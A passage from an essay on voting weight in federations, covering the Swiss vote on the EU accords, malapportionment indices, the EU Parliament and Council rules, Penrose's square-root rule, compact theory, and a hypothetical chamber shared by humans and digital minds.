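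A lower-house committee supported the plan by 15 votes to 10 but thought there might be a simpler solution, according to Swissinfo's *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords*. Parliament could call a one-off, or *sui generis*, referendum with a double majority because of the treaties' importance, without amending the constitution. In August the Federal Council rejected the draft amendment. According to La Télé's *Accords UE* (2026), the Council argued that the package is already constitutional, that the draft departs from constitutional procedure, and that it could set a precedent for future treaties.

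The Council of States instead asked for the approval of both voters and cantons, Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal* (2026) reported on October 1. After about 24 hours of debate, it approved much of the package but tightened the rules on referendums and immigration, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026).

The two committees preparing the package for the National Council, the lower house, then disagreed. Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports that the committee on political institutions voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum, and that two days later the foreign affairs committee voted 15 to 10 for an optional one. The foreign affairs committee also voted 16 to 8 against writing the package into the constitution. La Télé's *Accords avec l'UE* (2026) reports that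 a minority of that committee still wanted a one-off double majority, arguing that the treaties seriously affect Switzerland's internal structure. The National Council has set aside six days for the package in its session from November 30 to December 18, 2026.

Views on the procedure seem to follow views on the treaties fairly closely. The foreign affairs committee approved the central part of the package by 15 votes to 9, almost the same split as on the referendum. The Council of States is a partial exception, since it supported much of the package but still wanted the cantons to vote. The cantonal governments also approved the treaties, with conditions, according to Swissinfo, but under article 142 the voters of each canton would decide. Vatter calls the choice a "fundamental political question" rather than a legal one, and he expects the treaties to be less likely to pass if the conservative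 cantons carry more weight.

### Constitutional change and ordinary laws

Switzerland also gives small cantons a say over all legislation. The Council of States has two members from each full canton and one from each half-vote canton, and no federal law passes without its agreement. A deadlock cannot bring down the government, because Parliament elects the Federal Council for a fixed four-year term. If the chambers cannot agree on an amount in the annual budget, the lower figure applies. With these two rules, Switzerland avoids most of what went wrong in Australia in 1975.

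The Council of States and the referendum can produce opposite results even though both treat the cantons as equals. Amendments that Parliament proposes need a majority in the Council before they reach the voters. Eight of the ten proposals in the table were of this kind, so the cantons' own chamber had approved them before the cantons' voters rejected them. The votes of an upper chamber with equal seats are evidently a poor guide to what majorities in the small units want. A referendum measures this more directly, but voters can only accept or reject a text, while senators can amend it.

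A veto confined to the constitution restricts the majority less than one over all laws, because existing law stays in force when the veto is used and Parliament can go on governing. How much it protects depends on what the constitution contains. The Swiss constitution is long and detailed, and the federation may do only what it authorizes, so new federal tasks regularly come before the cantons. It also limits how long the federation may levy income tax and value-added tax. The present authority expires at the end of 2035, and renewing it will require a double majority. If the cantons refused, the authority would lapse and the federation would lose its main sources of revenue. On that one subject, their veto resembles the Australian Senate's power over supply, though the federation would have years of warning.

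The majority can also try to reach its goal through a law or treaty that does not need the cantons' approval. Swiss courts cannot strike down federal laws for violating the constitution, and nobody can challenge in court Parliament's decision on which kind of referendum a treaty requires. The cantons' main safeguard is that the Council of States takes part in that decision. In 2026 that chamber insisted on the cantonal vote after the government had decided against one.

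## How to measure unequal weight, and how it has grown

Under the same Swiss rule, a vote in Appenzell Innerrhoden weighs about 40 times as much as one in Zurich, and 9 percent of the country's voters could in theory block an amendment. The first figure compares two cantons, while the second adds up the voters in a coalition across the country. Political scientists call the gap between units' shares of seats and their shares of population *malapportionment*. They measure it in several ways, and the measures can move in opposite directions over time.

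The simplest measure is the highest number of people per seat in any unit divided by the lowest. In the invented federation of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Alder has eight million people for its one seat in the upper chamber and Birch has one million, so the ratio is 8. The ratio depends only on the two extremes, so it would still be 8 if ninety mid-sized units joined.

Another measure is the smallest share of the population that can elect a majority of the chamber. It is calculated by ranking the units from the fewest people per seat to the most, then adding up their populations until the units counted hold more than half the seats. Birch and Cedar hold two of the three seats with two million of the ten million people, or 20 percent. (The Swiss figure of 9 percent is lower partly because it counts only the voters needed to win each canton.) The measure assumes that all members from the same unit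 vote together, which Australian senators rarely do.

The third measure is an index that covers every unit at once. If s is a unit's share of the seats and p its share of the population, the index is half the sum of the differences between s and p, ignoring minus signs:

index = ½ × Σ |s − p|

Alder has 33.3 percent of the seats and 80 percent of the people, a difference of 46.7 points. Birch and Cedar each have 33.3 percent of the seats and 10 percent of the people, a difference of 23.3 points. The three differences add up to 93.3 points, and half of that is 46.7, or 0.47. The total is halved because it counts each misplaced seat twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. Making the chamber proportional would require moving 47 percent of its seats.

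When all units have the same number of seats, the index cannot exceed 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of units. It approaches this ceiling when nearly everyone lives in one unit. The ceiling is 0.67 for three units and 0.98 for fifty, so the same score can mean very different things in different chambers.

### Upper chambers compared

Samuels and Snyder (2001) made the index the usual measure with *The Value of a Vote*, which calculated it for 78 countries but only 25 upper chambers. They found that federalism and country size account for the variation among upper chambers. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting (2002), in *Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures*, list the fifteen upper chambers that scored 0.20 or more in that data, including those of Argentina, Brazil, the United States, Switzerland, Australia and Germany. In all fifteen countries the lower house scored less than half as much as the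 upper, and in most of them less than a quarter.

Newer data show the same contrast. *Distorted Democracies* (Beramendi, Boix and colleagues, 2022) covers elections in 65 democracies, 13 of them with data on an upper house. The index averaged 0.26 for upper houses and 0.06 for lower ones.

The widest comparison of upper chambers is *Engineered Majorities* (Moran 2022), an early version of research on 49 of them. The American Senate has the ninth-highest index, at 0.36, and the fifth-highest ratio, at 74, though the ratio is about 67 when calculated from census totals. Moran also reverses the majority measure, calculating the smallest share of seats that a majority of the population can hold. In the United States, the nine largest states have just over half the people and 18 percent of the senators. Only Indonesia, Argentina, the Dominican Republic and the Republic of the Congo have a lower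 share, with Indonesia at 12 percent.

A chamber can be very unequal on one measure and moderate on another. Moran finds huge gaps between the largest and smallest units in Algeria, Cameroon and Kazakhstan but a fairly low index, and roughly the reverse in Haiti. She concludes that the average matters more than the extremes for whether a minority can control the chamber. This makes sense because one tiny unit has only a few votes in the chamber.

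### Changes since the foundings

The table applies all three measures to the three senates at their founding and now. The Swiss ratios compare people per full vote, so a half-vote canton's population counts twice.

| Senate | Year | Units compared | Ratio | Smallest population share electing a majority | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1790 | Virginia, Delaware | 12.7 | 27% | 0.27 |
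| United States | 2025 | California, Wyoming | 67 | 17% | 0.36 |
| Australia | 1901 | New South Wales, Tasmania | 7.9 | 32% | 0.34 |
| Australia | 2025 | New South Wales, Tasmania | 15 | 23% | 0.30 |
| Switzerland | 1850 | Bern, Uri | 32 | 22% | 0.32 |
| Switzerland | 2024 | Zurich, Appenzell Innerrhoden | 49 | 18% | 0.35 |

The first American census, as reprinted in Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*, counted 747,610 people in Virginia and 59,096 in Delaware, a ratio of 12.7. Among free people the ratio was 9.1, because Virginians held 292,627 people in slavery. Virginia's total includes what later became West Virginia (U.S. Census Bureau, 2002) but excludes Kentucky, which Virginia still governed. Adding Kentucky raises the ratio for the whole population to 13.9. The other two American figures for 1790 count Kentucky with Virginia and Maine with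 Massachusetts. The seven smallest states had 27 percent of the population in the census, which confirmed the estimate James Wilson had used in 1787.

Most of the American increase came from new states. Virginia now has only 8.4 times as many people as Delaware, and the widest gap among the original thirteen, between New York and Delaware, is 19 to 1. California and Wyoming, now the most and least populous states, joined in 1850 and 1890. The ratio between the largest and smallest states has not grown steadily. In 1900 New York had 7,268,894 people and Nevada had 42,335, a ratio of 172, far above today's.

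In Australia the ratio has nearly doubled while the index has fallen. Queensland and Western Australia have grown faster than the country as a whole, so the population is spread more evenly among the states, even though Tasmania has fallen further behind New South Wales. The 1901 figures leave out most Aboriginal people, whom the constitution then excluded from the count. The majority measure depends on a threshold, so a few seats can change it sharply. It moved toward greater inequality because the territories gained four senators in the 1970s. Tasmania, South Australia, Western Australia and the two territories together elect 40 of the 76 senators. Without the territories, a majority would require a fourth state, and the smallest four have about 42 percent of the six states' population.

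Switzerland's half votes reduce the gap between Zurich and Appenzell Innerrhoden to 49 to 1. It would be about 98 to 1 if every canton counted equally. The actual gap is smaller among eligible voters, at 40 to 1, because Zurich has many foreign residents who cannot vote.

### What the extra weight buys

Most research on the effects of unequal weight concerns money, because spending per head is easy to compare with seats per head. Lee and Oppenheimer (1999), in *Sizing Up the Senate*, found that less populous American states consistently receive more federal funding per head than populous ones. Atlas and colleagues (1995) estimated a much larger effect than Lee and Oppenheimer did. They attributed a difference of $1,148 per head between Wyoming and California in 1990 to unequal representation. That amount was about a third of federal spending per head in Wyoming that year.

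Lee (2000), in *Senate Representation and Coalition Building in Distributive Politics*, explains how such a gap could arise. All senators' votes are equally useful to someone trying to pass a spending bill, but some cost less to win. In the invented federation, a grant of $100 per resident costs $100 million in Birch and $800 million in Alder. Each grant wins one vote in the upper chamber, so anyone short of a vote would rather give the money to Birch. Lee's earlier *Representation and public policy* (1998) finds the advantage mainly in programs where Congress writes a formula for distributing the money, which leaves officials little discretion.

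Ansolabehere and colleagues use a model to show that unequal votes are not enough to give small units extra bargaining power. In the model, a member of the lower house proposes how to divide a budget among equal-sized districts, and both houses must approve. A senator votes yes if the proposal funds at least half the voters in the senator's state. In the invented federation, a proposer needs six of the ten votes in the lower house, and can get them by funding five districts in Alder and the one in Birch. Funding these districts also wins the votes of the senators from Alder and Birch, who are a majority of the upper chamber. The proposer can therefore win both houses without funding any more districts, so the small units gain no bargaining power from the second chamber, and every district in the model receives the same amount on average.

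The small-state advantage returns if the upper chamber needs more than a simple majority, if it can propose spending, or if the money comes in large amounts that cannot be divided among districts. The American Senate has long required 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills, and it can rewrite spending bills that begin in the House. The model therefore gives a reason to expect some small-state advantage there, and a smaller one in chambers like the Australian Senate, which cannot amend the main money bills.

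Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa raise a more damaging challenge to the evidence in *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* (2013). They point out that every state has two senators, so senators per head is two divided by population. Anything else that changes with population will look like an effect of the Senate. Suppose a state of one million people receives $1 billion a year, its population grows by 10 percent, and Congress does not change the amount. Spending falls from $1,000 to $909 per head, and senators per million people fall from 2 to 1.8. Nobody has used political power, but a study that follows states over time will show a link between spending per head and representation.

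Larcinese and colleagues used federal spending data from 1978 to 2002 to separate the effect of a state's size from that of its population growth. Once they accounted for growth, the small-state advantage shrank substantially and remained only in defense spending. The five fastest-growing states lost between 1.3 and 5 percent of their federal money on average, regardless of size. The standard method also showed its strongest effect in direct payments to individuals, such as Social Security. Senators can hardly steer these payments toward particular states, which suggests that the method was measuring something other than bargaining.

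The covid pandemic offered a cleaner test, because Congress wrote four large relief laws within about a year and old budgets mattered less. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, found that one additional member of Congress per million residents predicted $670 more aid to state and local governments per resident. That is roughly the gap between Montana, with three members for one million people, and Arkansas, with six for three million. The estimate barely changed when they allowed for lost tax revenue, unemployment and the size of each state's public sector. Their measure counts House seats as well as senators. Because they compared states at one time, some unmeasured difference between states could still explain part of the result. But many of the aid formulas guaranteed each state a minimum amount, as we would expect if the laws' sponsors won small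 states' votes with aid that was large per resident but small in total.

The extra aid seems to have reduced deaths. *Health Impacts of Federal Pandemic Aid to State and Local Governments* uses the same differences in representation to estimate that every extra $1,000 of aid per resident led to 38 fewer deaths per 100,000 residents from 2020 through 2022. If both estimates are right, one more member of Congress per million people meant about 25 fewer deaths per 100,000. *Paradox of Redistribution*, however, finds that over-represented states in Brazil get disproportionate transfers that hinder their development.

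Evidence from other federations supports the pandemic study's finding. Tiberiu Dragu and Jonathan Rodden compared nine of them, including Australia and Switzerland, over three decades. University of Illinois' *Not all citizens' votes created equal* reports their finding that, other things being equal, the most over-represented units can expect more than twice as much federal money per head as the most under-represented. But Axios' *Which states get more federal money than they send* (2025) lists New Mexico, Maryland and Virginia as the states with the largest net gains per head in 2022. None is among the ten smallest, and Virginia is larger than average. Representation probably does bring small units more money, but income, age and the location of federal jobs can easily outweigh it.

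Malapportionment has a less predictable effect on which side wins, because that depends on who lives in the small units. Beramendi and colleagues found that the over-represented districts leaned left in almost half the legislatures they studied, although many political scientists had expected malapportionment to favor the right. Larcinese and colleagues cite research showing that Senate apportionment under-represents Black and Hispanic Americans.

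### A chamber split between humans and digital minds

Suppose the world of 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds has a chamber in which each group elects half the members. Humans make up 0.99 percent of the population but hold 50 percent of the seats. Each group's share of seats differs from its share of the population by 49.01 percentage points, so the index is 0.49. Each seat held by digital minds represents 100 times as many individuals as each seat held by humans.

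With only two units, the index cannot exceed 0.5. If there are r digital minds for every human, it equals ½ − 1/(1 + r), and the last term quickly becomes negligible as r grows.

| Digital minds per human | Human share of population | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.409 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.490 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.499 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.499999 |

Across the last three rows, the weight of a human's vote rises from 100 to a million times that of a digital mind's, but the index rises by less than 0.01 because it measures the share of seats that are misplaced. At 100 to 1, a proportional chamber would give humans only 1 percent of the seats, so 49 of their 50 percentage points are already surplus, and further growth in the digital population can add at most one more. Electing the entire chamber by human votes would raise the index to 0.99 and its ceiling to 1,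 but the index would be just as insensitive to further growth. The ratio of vote weights has no ceiling and rises with the digital population.

Even so, a ratio of 100 has precedents. In 1900, New York had more than 100 times as many people as Nevada. In Argentina, each of the 24 districts elects three senators, and in the 2022 census Buenos Aires province had about 94 times as many people as Tierra del Fuego. Argentina's index is about 0.45, so on both measures its Senate looks much like the chamber split between humans and digital minds.

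The difference is in the share of the population that holds half the seats. In Argentina, the twelve smallest districts have half the senators and about 14 percent of the population. In the United States, the 25 smallest states have half the senators and 16 percent of the population. Humans would have half the seats with 1 percent of the population. Nevada had an even smaller share of the US population in 1900, but it had only 2 of 90 senators and couldn't block anything without allies.

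The majority measure works poorly for this chamber. If members from each side always vote together, neither side can pass anything alone, so a majority requires the whole population. Moran finds a milder form of this in the upper house of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where three national communities each elect a third of the members and none can form a majority without votes from another. But if digital minds elected their half from 50 equal districts and humans held the other 50 seats as a bloc, humans would need the support of only one digital district to form a majority. The smallest share of the population that could elect a majority would drop from 100 percent to 3 percent, although humans would have the same number of seats as before. The share of the population needed to block a bill is more informative here. It is 1 percent in both cases, provided that a tied vote fails.

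A digital population's ratio to humans could also grow much faster than the American ratio has. The American ratio took 235 years to grow about fivefold. A digital population that doubled every year would reach a fivefold increase in a little over two years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in ten weeks.

Lee's argument about cheap votes would apply especially strongly here. A benefit of $100 for every human would cost $800 billion, which is $1 for each digital mind, or 10 cents each if their number grew tenfold. Digital minds could therefore afford to treat humans very generously in return for their votes. But a small American state that asks for too much can lose its place in the coalition to another small state, whereas nobody could replace a united human half. Studies of small states are therefore little help in estimating how much that half might demand.

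## Graded weights and the European Union's double majority

The European Union's rules fall between a chamber in which humans and digital minds each elect half the members, whatever their populations, and one with seats strictly proportional to population. Larger member countries have more weight than smaller ones, but less than their populations alone would give them. An EU law normally needs the agreement of both the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of one minister from each of the 27 national governments.

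### Dividing the Parliament's seats

The EU treaties require *degressive proportionality* in the European Parliament, which means that a larger country gets more seats than a smaller one but fewer seats per inhabitant. No country may have fewer than 6 seats or more than 96, and the total may not exceed 751. The European Council (2023) defined the principle more exactly when it set the current seats, requiring that, before rounding, each member from a more populous country represent more people than each member from a less populous one.

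In the European Parliament, Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6. Germany has about 145 times Malta's population but only 16 times its seats, so a German member represents about 870,000 people and a Maltese member about 96,000. Many distributions would satisfy the definition of degressive proportionality, so countries between these two in size can still dispute how many seats each should get.

In 2011 a parliamentary committee asked seven mathematicians and a political scientist for a formula that would end the "political bartering" over seats. Grimmett (2011), in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*, describes the answer they reached at a meeting he directed in Cambridge. Each country gets five base seats, plus more in proportion to its population, up to the limit of 96:

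seats = 5 + p/d, rounded up, but never more than 96

Here p is the country's population and d is the number of people per additional seat, chosen so that the seats add up to the intended size of the Parliament. For a Parliament of 751 and the 27 member states of 2011, which included the United Kingdom but not Croatia, d was 819,000.

France had 64,714,074 people. Dividing by 819,000 gives 79.02, and adding the five base seats gives 84.02, which rounds up to 85 seats. Hungary had 10,014,324 people, which gives 12.23 plus five, or 17.23, and rounds up to 18 seats. France had about 6.5 times Hungary's population and would have had 4.7 times its seats. Grimmett points out that every member state gets the same number of base seats, while the rest are distributed in proportion to population so that citizens count equally, at least until a country reaches the limit. Only Germany reached it, and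 would otherwise have had 105 seats.

Rounding can cause slight violations of the principle. Belgium had a few more people than Portugal and would have received 19 seats to Portugal's 18, so each Belgian member would have represented fewer people than each Portuguese member. The Cambridge group therefore recommended applying the test before rounding. The governments later included this rule in their definition, but they have never adopted the formula.

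The reason is that the formula would have taken seats from some countries. France had 74 and would have gained 11, but Hungary would have lost four of its 22, and Greece, Belgium, Portugal and the Czech Republic three or four each. Grimmett recalls that members from several medium-sized countries were "particularly implacable" when the committee discussed the plan. In April 2011 the committee dropped it and proposed talks with the governments about finding a formula. A later review of the options, *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018), still called the loss of seats a major political obstacle. The European Council has to agree unanimously on the distribution, so any country that would lose seats can block it.

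Recently, governments have avoided taking seats from any country by enlarging the Parliament. Britain gave up 73 seats when it left in 2020. The remaining members shared out 27 and kept the rest in reserve. In 2023 the Parliament proposed using 11 of the reserved seats. Agence Europe's *Agreement in EU Council on European Parliament chamber set at 720 MEPs* reports that the governments then added two seats for France and one each for Belgium and Poland. The total rose from 705 to 720, and twelve countries gained seats while none lost any.

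Only 31 seats are now left below the limit. CEP's *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (2026) finds that the Parliament would exceed it if all six Western Balkan countries joined at once. Even at the minimum of six seats each, they would need 36. Some current member states would have to give up seats, or all of them would have to agree to change the treaty.

The European Council asked the Parliament to propose a permanent method for allocating its seats by the end of 2026. One idea before the constitutional committee, described in Müller's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), would leave the national seats unequal and fill additional seats from EU-wide party lists, so that each party's total matched its share of all the votes cast in the Union. In May 2026 the committee was still considering its options, according to the European Commission's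 *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026).

### Counting governments and people in the Council

The Council of the European Union counts both member states and people, as the Swiss do when they amend their constitution, but it requires more than a bare majority of each. The Council's *Qualified majority* explains the rule, which governs about 80 percent of EU legislation. A proposal needs the votes of 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27), and those states must have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal does not come from the Commission (the EU's executive) or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72 percent (20 of 27).

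It takes at least four states to block a proposal on population grounds. Suppose Germany, France and Italy oppose a law that the other 24 countries support. On 2025 figures, the three have about 47 percent of the EU's population, which leaves the supporters with about 53 percent, short of the required 65 percent. The law still passes because only three states oppose it. If Malta, with 0.13 percent of the population, also opposes it, the law fails.

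The three largest countries thus need an ally, but it can be a very small one. Small countries can also block a law by numbers alone. The thirteen smallest members have slightly less than 10 percent of the EU's population, and if they all vote no, only 14 states remain in favor. That share of the population is close to the smallest minority that could in theory stop a Swiss amendment. However, Ireland, Bulgaria, Denmark, Cyprus and nine other governments would all have to agree, which might not happen often.

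New members would strengthen the small countries in the count of states. The six Western Balkan countries would cast 18 percent of the votes in a Council of 33 but have less than 4 percent of the enlarged Union's population. In October 2025 the European Parliament nevertheless voted narrowly, by 310 to 277, to ask for a change that would probably help small states further. Its resolution, *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025), calls for a new definition of the qualified majority to improve the balance between larger and smaller countries, with higher thresholds for the most sensitive decisions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves report calling for review of treaties* describes the aim as "more weight" for the smallest members.

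The European Commission answered that a new definition would require changing the treaties. It regards them as "enlargement proof" in principle, since each institution can add members. Its own review of how to prepare for enlargement followed on October 6, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026), the Commission concluded that the existing treaties can accommodate a larger Union. It also proposed safeguards against new members that seriously backslide, and these could include suspending their votes in the Council.

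The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026) notes that the review also discusses clauses that let governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority. But using such a clause requires a unanimous decision. Duff's *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) had predicted in September that such proposals would not prevent gridlock in the institutions. Andrew Duff had seen governments and colleagues decline to reform after he promoted the Cambridge formula as a member of the Parliament in 2011. For now the debate is mostly about which decisions should need unanimity, and the 55 and 65 percent thresholds seem likely to stay.

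### Penrose's square root

Both EU rules came from bargaining, and neither establishes how much more weight a country ten times as large should have. The English psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed an answer in 1946, while considering how the United Nations might vote. He asked how often a country's vote would change the outcome, which can be quite different from how many votes it holds.

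*Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) uses Luxembourg to illustrate the difference between voting weight and voting power. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy each had four votes in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass, so Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour. This could never happen, because each of them had an even number of votes. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, even though it had a quarter of Germany's votes with about one two-hundredth of Germany's population.

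Penrose's measure of power is the probability that one voter changes the result if all the others vote at random, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) defines it. Suppose a country has K other voters, an even number, and each tosses a fair coin to decide between yes and no. The remaining voter decides the outcome only if they tie. There are 2^K ways for them to vote, of which K!/((K/2)!)² are ties. For a large country the probability of a tie is therefore approximately

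√(2/πK)

With a million voters this probability is about 1 in 1,250, and with 100 million it is about 1 in 12,500. A hundredfold increase in the electorate reduces the probability only tenfold because, when voters choose by coin toss, the typical margin in votes grows only with the square root of their number.

A citizen's influence on a decision in the Council is the probability that their vote is decisive within their country, multiplied by the probability that the country's vote is decisive in the Council. To make this product equal for all citizens, a country's power in the Council must be proportional to the square root of its population. A country with 100 times as many people as another should have ten times its power.

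Życzkowski and Słomczyński, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, built a voting system on this result, which became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise. Each country's weight would be proportional to the square root of its population, and a proposal would pass with 62 percent of the total weight. They chose 62 percent because at that threshold each country's calculated power almost exactly matched its weight, at least in the 25-member EU of 2004.

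The table compares the power of three countries under this plan with their power under the draft EU constitution of the time, which required a majority of the states and 60 percent of the population. The present rule is a later version of that design.

| Country | Share of population | Power under the draft constitution | Power under the square-root plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.2% | 13.4% | 10.4% |
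| Poland | 8.4% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

In this comparison, a double majority favors large countries, which gain from the count of people, and very small ones, which gain from the count of states, at the expense of those in the middle. *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008) recounts that about 50 scientists supported the square-root plan in an open letter in 2004, and that Poland took it to a Brussels summit in 2007 under the slogan "The square root or death". The other governments did not adopt it. The plan would have raised Poland's power only slightly but cut Germany's by more than a fifth, so Poland probably supported it partly out of self-interest.

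A more serious problem is that people do not vote by tossing coins. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that some coalitions are more likely than others, and say that their index measures potential rather than actual power. But the result is very sensitive to the coin-toss assumption. If each of a million voters has a 51 percent chance of voting yes, the expected margin is 20,000 votes and the chance of a tie is practically zero.

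Defenders of the square root rule can reply that a constitution should last for decades and should not depend on which way a country leans now. That is a good reason to ignore current opinion, but it doesn't justify treating each vote as an independent coin toss. Suppose instead that the chance of a yes vote is the same for everyone but changes from one issue to the next, and is as likely to be 45 or 55 percent as 50. The probability of a tie is then inversely proportional to the number of voters rather than to its square root, so a hundredfold larger electorate makes a tie a hundred times less likely. By Penrose's own reasoning, countries should then have power in proportion to their populations. The square root is right for people who make up their minds independently, and much less so for people who respond to the same parties and news. Copies of a single digital mind would be an extreme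 case, since they would tend to vote alike on everything.

### The German court's objection

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered unequal votes from a different perspective in 2009, when it reviewed the Treaty of Lisbon, which set the EU's present voting rules. The court announced in *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009) that the treaty was constitutional but that an accompanying German law gave the national legislature too little say in EU affairs.

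The court noted that a vote for the European Parliament could weigh about twelve times as much in a small country as in a large one. Federations allow imbalances like this in a second chamber, such as the American or Australian Senate, but the court held that they do not allow them in the house that represents the people, because there each citizen is entitled to an equal vote. A majority in the European Parliament therefore need not represent a majority of Europeans, and the court did not regard the Parliament as the representative body of a single European people. It accepted the arrangement because it saw the EU as an association of sovereign states whose citizens were represented mainly through their national parliaments, but a European federal state would have to meet a stricter standard.

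Schonberger, in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, calls the court's route to approving the treaty tortuous. The court could consistently criticize the unequal votes and approve the treaty if only members of a single people have a claim to equal votes, but then the inequality it described at such length had little bearing on the case. A better formula would not answer the court's objection. Penrose's rule was designed for a council in which each country casts a single vote for all its citizens, and it gives no reason to depart from equal votes in a parliament that represents one people.

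### How the units affect the result

Graded rules also give units a reason to divide. Czechoslovakia split in 1993, and its two successors joined the EU in 2004. The Cambridge formula of 2011 would have given the Czech Republic 18 seats and Slovakia 12, or 30 together. With the same divisor, it would have given a single country with their combined population of 15.9 million 25 seats, mainly because that country would have had only one set of base seats. The square-root plan would give the two states about 40 percent more combined weight than a united Czechoslovakia. In the Council, they count as two states toward the 55 percent threshold instead of one. Only strictly proportional weights would be unaffected by the split, apart from rounding.

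This is a much larger problem in the world of 8 billion humans and 800 billion digital minds. If each population forms one unit, the digital unit is 100 times as large and has ten times the weight under the square-root rule, so humans hold one eleventh of the total, or about 9 percent. If the digital population instead forms 100 units of 8 billion minds, each has the same weight as the human unit, and humans hold 1 part in 101, or about 1 percent. The table shows what happens when either side forms more units, assuming units on the same side are equal in size.

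| Human units | Digital units | Human share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 9.1% |

The populations are the same in every row. With 100 digital units, humans have no more weight than their share of the population, and with 10,000 they have about a tenth of that share. If humans divide into 100 countries and digital minds stay together, the two groups have exactly equal weight, even though the rule was supposed to moderate equality between them. If the digital population increased tenfold and both sides remained single units, the human share would fall from 9 percent to about 3.

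Luxembourg's experience suggests that even a 9 percent weight might give the human unit no power. With only one digital unit, that unit could pass anything alone unless the threshold were above 91 percent. With 100 digital units, the human unit would have less weight but might have more power, since it could decide the outcome whenever the others were almost evenly divided. If the digital units always voted together, the human unit would again have no power.

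The Council's rule is even more sensitive to how the units are drawn. With one human unit and one digital unit, and without the four-state condition, a law needs both units to reach 55 percent of them, so humans can veto every law. With 100 digital units, all 101 units have equal populations, so a law needs 66 of them to reach 65 percent of the population. The digital units can supply all 66, so humans cannot block a law on their own.

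A graded rule therefore offers humans little protection unless something also controls the number of units. In the EU, a new country can join only if every existing member agrees. Any government could keep out a region that broke away from a member state, so a member cannot gain votes just by dividing itself. Humans could ask for a similar veto over new digital units, which would probably protect them more than the choice of a square root or any other formula. But humans already live in nearly 200 countries, so digital minds could fairly object to being counted as a single unit.

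## Two justifications for equal weight, compact and nation

A voting formula cannot settle whether digital minds should count as one unit or a hundred, because the units must be chosen before the formula can be applied. Federations face a similar question about their states, such as why Wyoming should count as a unit at all and why it should count for as much as California. American politicians and judges have given two main answers, which start from different accounts of who made the Constitution.

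*Compact theory* is the view that a federation is an agreement among its units, which keep their standing as parties to it. Ellsworth and Bedford relied on something like it in 1787. As an argument for equal votes, it runs as follows:

1. The units existed before the federation, as self-governing bodies.
2. Each of them could have refused to join.
3. Equal weight was a condition of their joining.
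4. An agreement binds the successors of the people who made it.
5. So the federation still owes each unit equal weight.

*National theory* is the view that a single people creates a federation and gives its units whatever standing they have. On this view, the American people chose equal votes for the states as part of a larger plan, and they may judge that choice by its results. A small state can object that a change would be unwise or would break the rules for amendment, but not that the nation owes it an equal vote.

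### Federal and national features

Critics of the proposed Constitution complained that it would turn a league of states into a single national government. Madison answered them in January 1788 in *The Federalist 39*. He called a feature federal if it treated the states as separate parties, and national if it treated Americans as one people. He then asked five questions about the plan.

| Question | Madison's answer | His reason |
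|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the Constitution? | Federal | The people of each state decide for that state alone |
| Where do lawmakers get their power? | Mixed | The House represents people by number, the Senate represents states as "co-equal societies" |
| On whom do the laws act? | Mostly national | They act on individuals, with a few exceptions such as lawsuits between states |
| How far do federal powers reach? | Federal | They cover only listed subjects |
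| Who can amend the Constitution? | Neither | An amendment needs more than a majority, counted by states, but fewer than all of them |

Compact theorists rely mainly on Madison's account of who establishes the Constitution. He reasoned that if Americans had acted as one nation, a majority of the people or of the states would have bound the rest. Instead, a state that refused to ratify would not be bound. North Carolina stayed out until November 1789 and Rhode Island until May 1790, while the new government was already operating.

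He did not mention in the essay that his answer about amendments has an exception. He wrote that a wholly federal plan would need every state's agreement to any change. Article V comes close to this for the Senate, since no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. Here the Constitution treats the states much as compact theory would, though other parts of it are national.

### Who may judge a broken compact

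Ten years later Madison and Thomas Jefferson used the idea of a compact against federal laws. Congress had made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government, and prosecutors charged about a dozen newspaper editors from Jefferson's party. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Kentucky and Virginia Resolutions, 1798–1799* includes the protests the two men wrote for state legislatures. Madison's text for Virginia held that the states, as parties to the compact, could "interpose" when the federal government seized powers they had not granted. Jefferson's text for Kentucky went further, arguing that because the parties had no common judge, each state could decide for itself whether someone had broken the agreement and what to do about it. In 1799 Kentucky's legislature named the remedy nullification, which meant treating an unauthorized federal law as void.

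The small states did not rally to this theory. Maryland had voted for an equal Senate in 1787, but its House of Delegates rejected Kentucky's resolutions by 58 votes to 14, according to *Contemporary Opinion of the Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions*. Virginia had voted against an equal Senate, and so had South Carolina, which took up the theory a generation later. Kentucky was not one of the original parties to the compact, because it had been part of Virginia until 1792. These states wanted a defense against particular federal laws, which had little to do with equal votes in the Senate.

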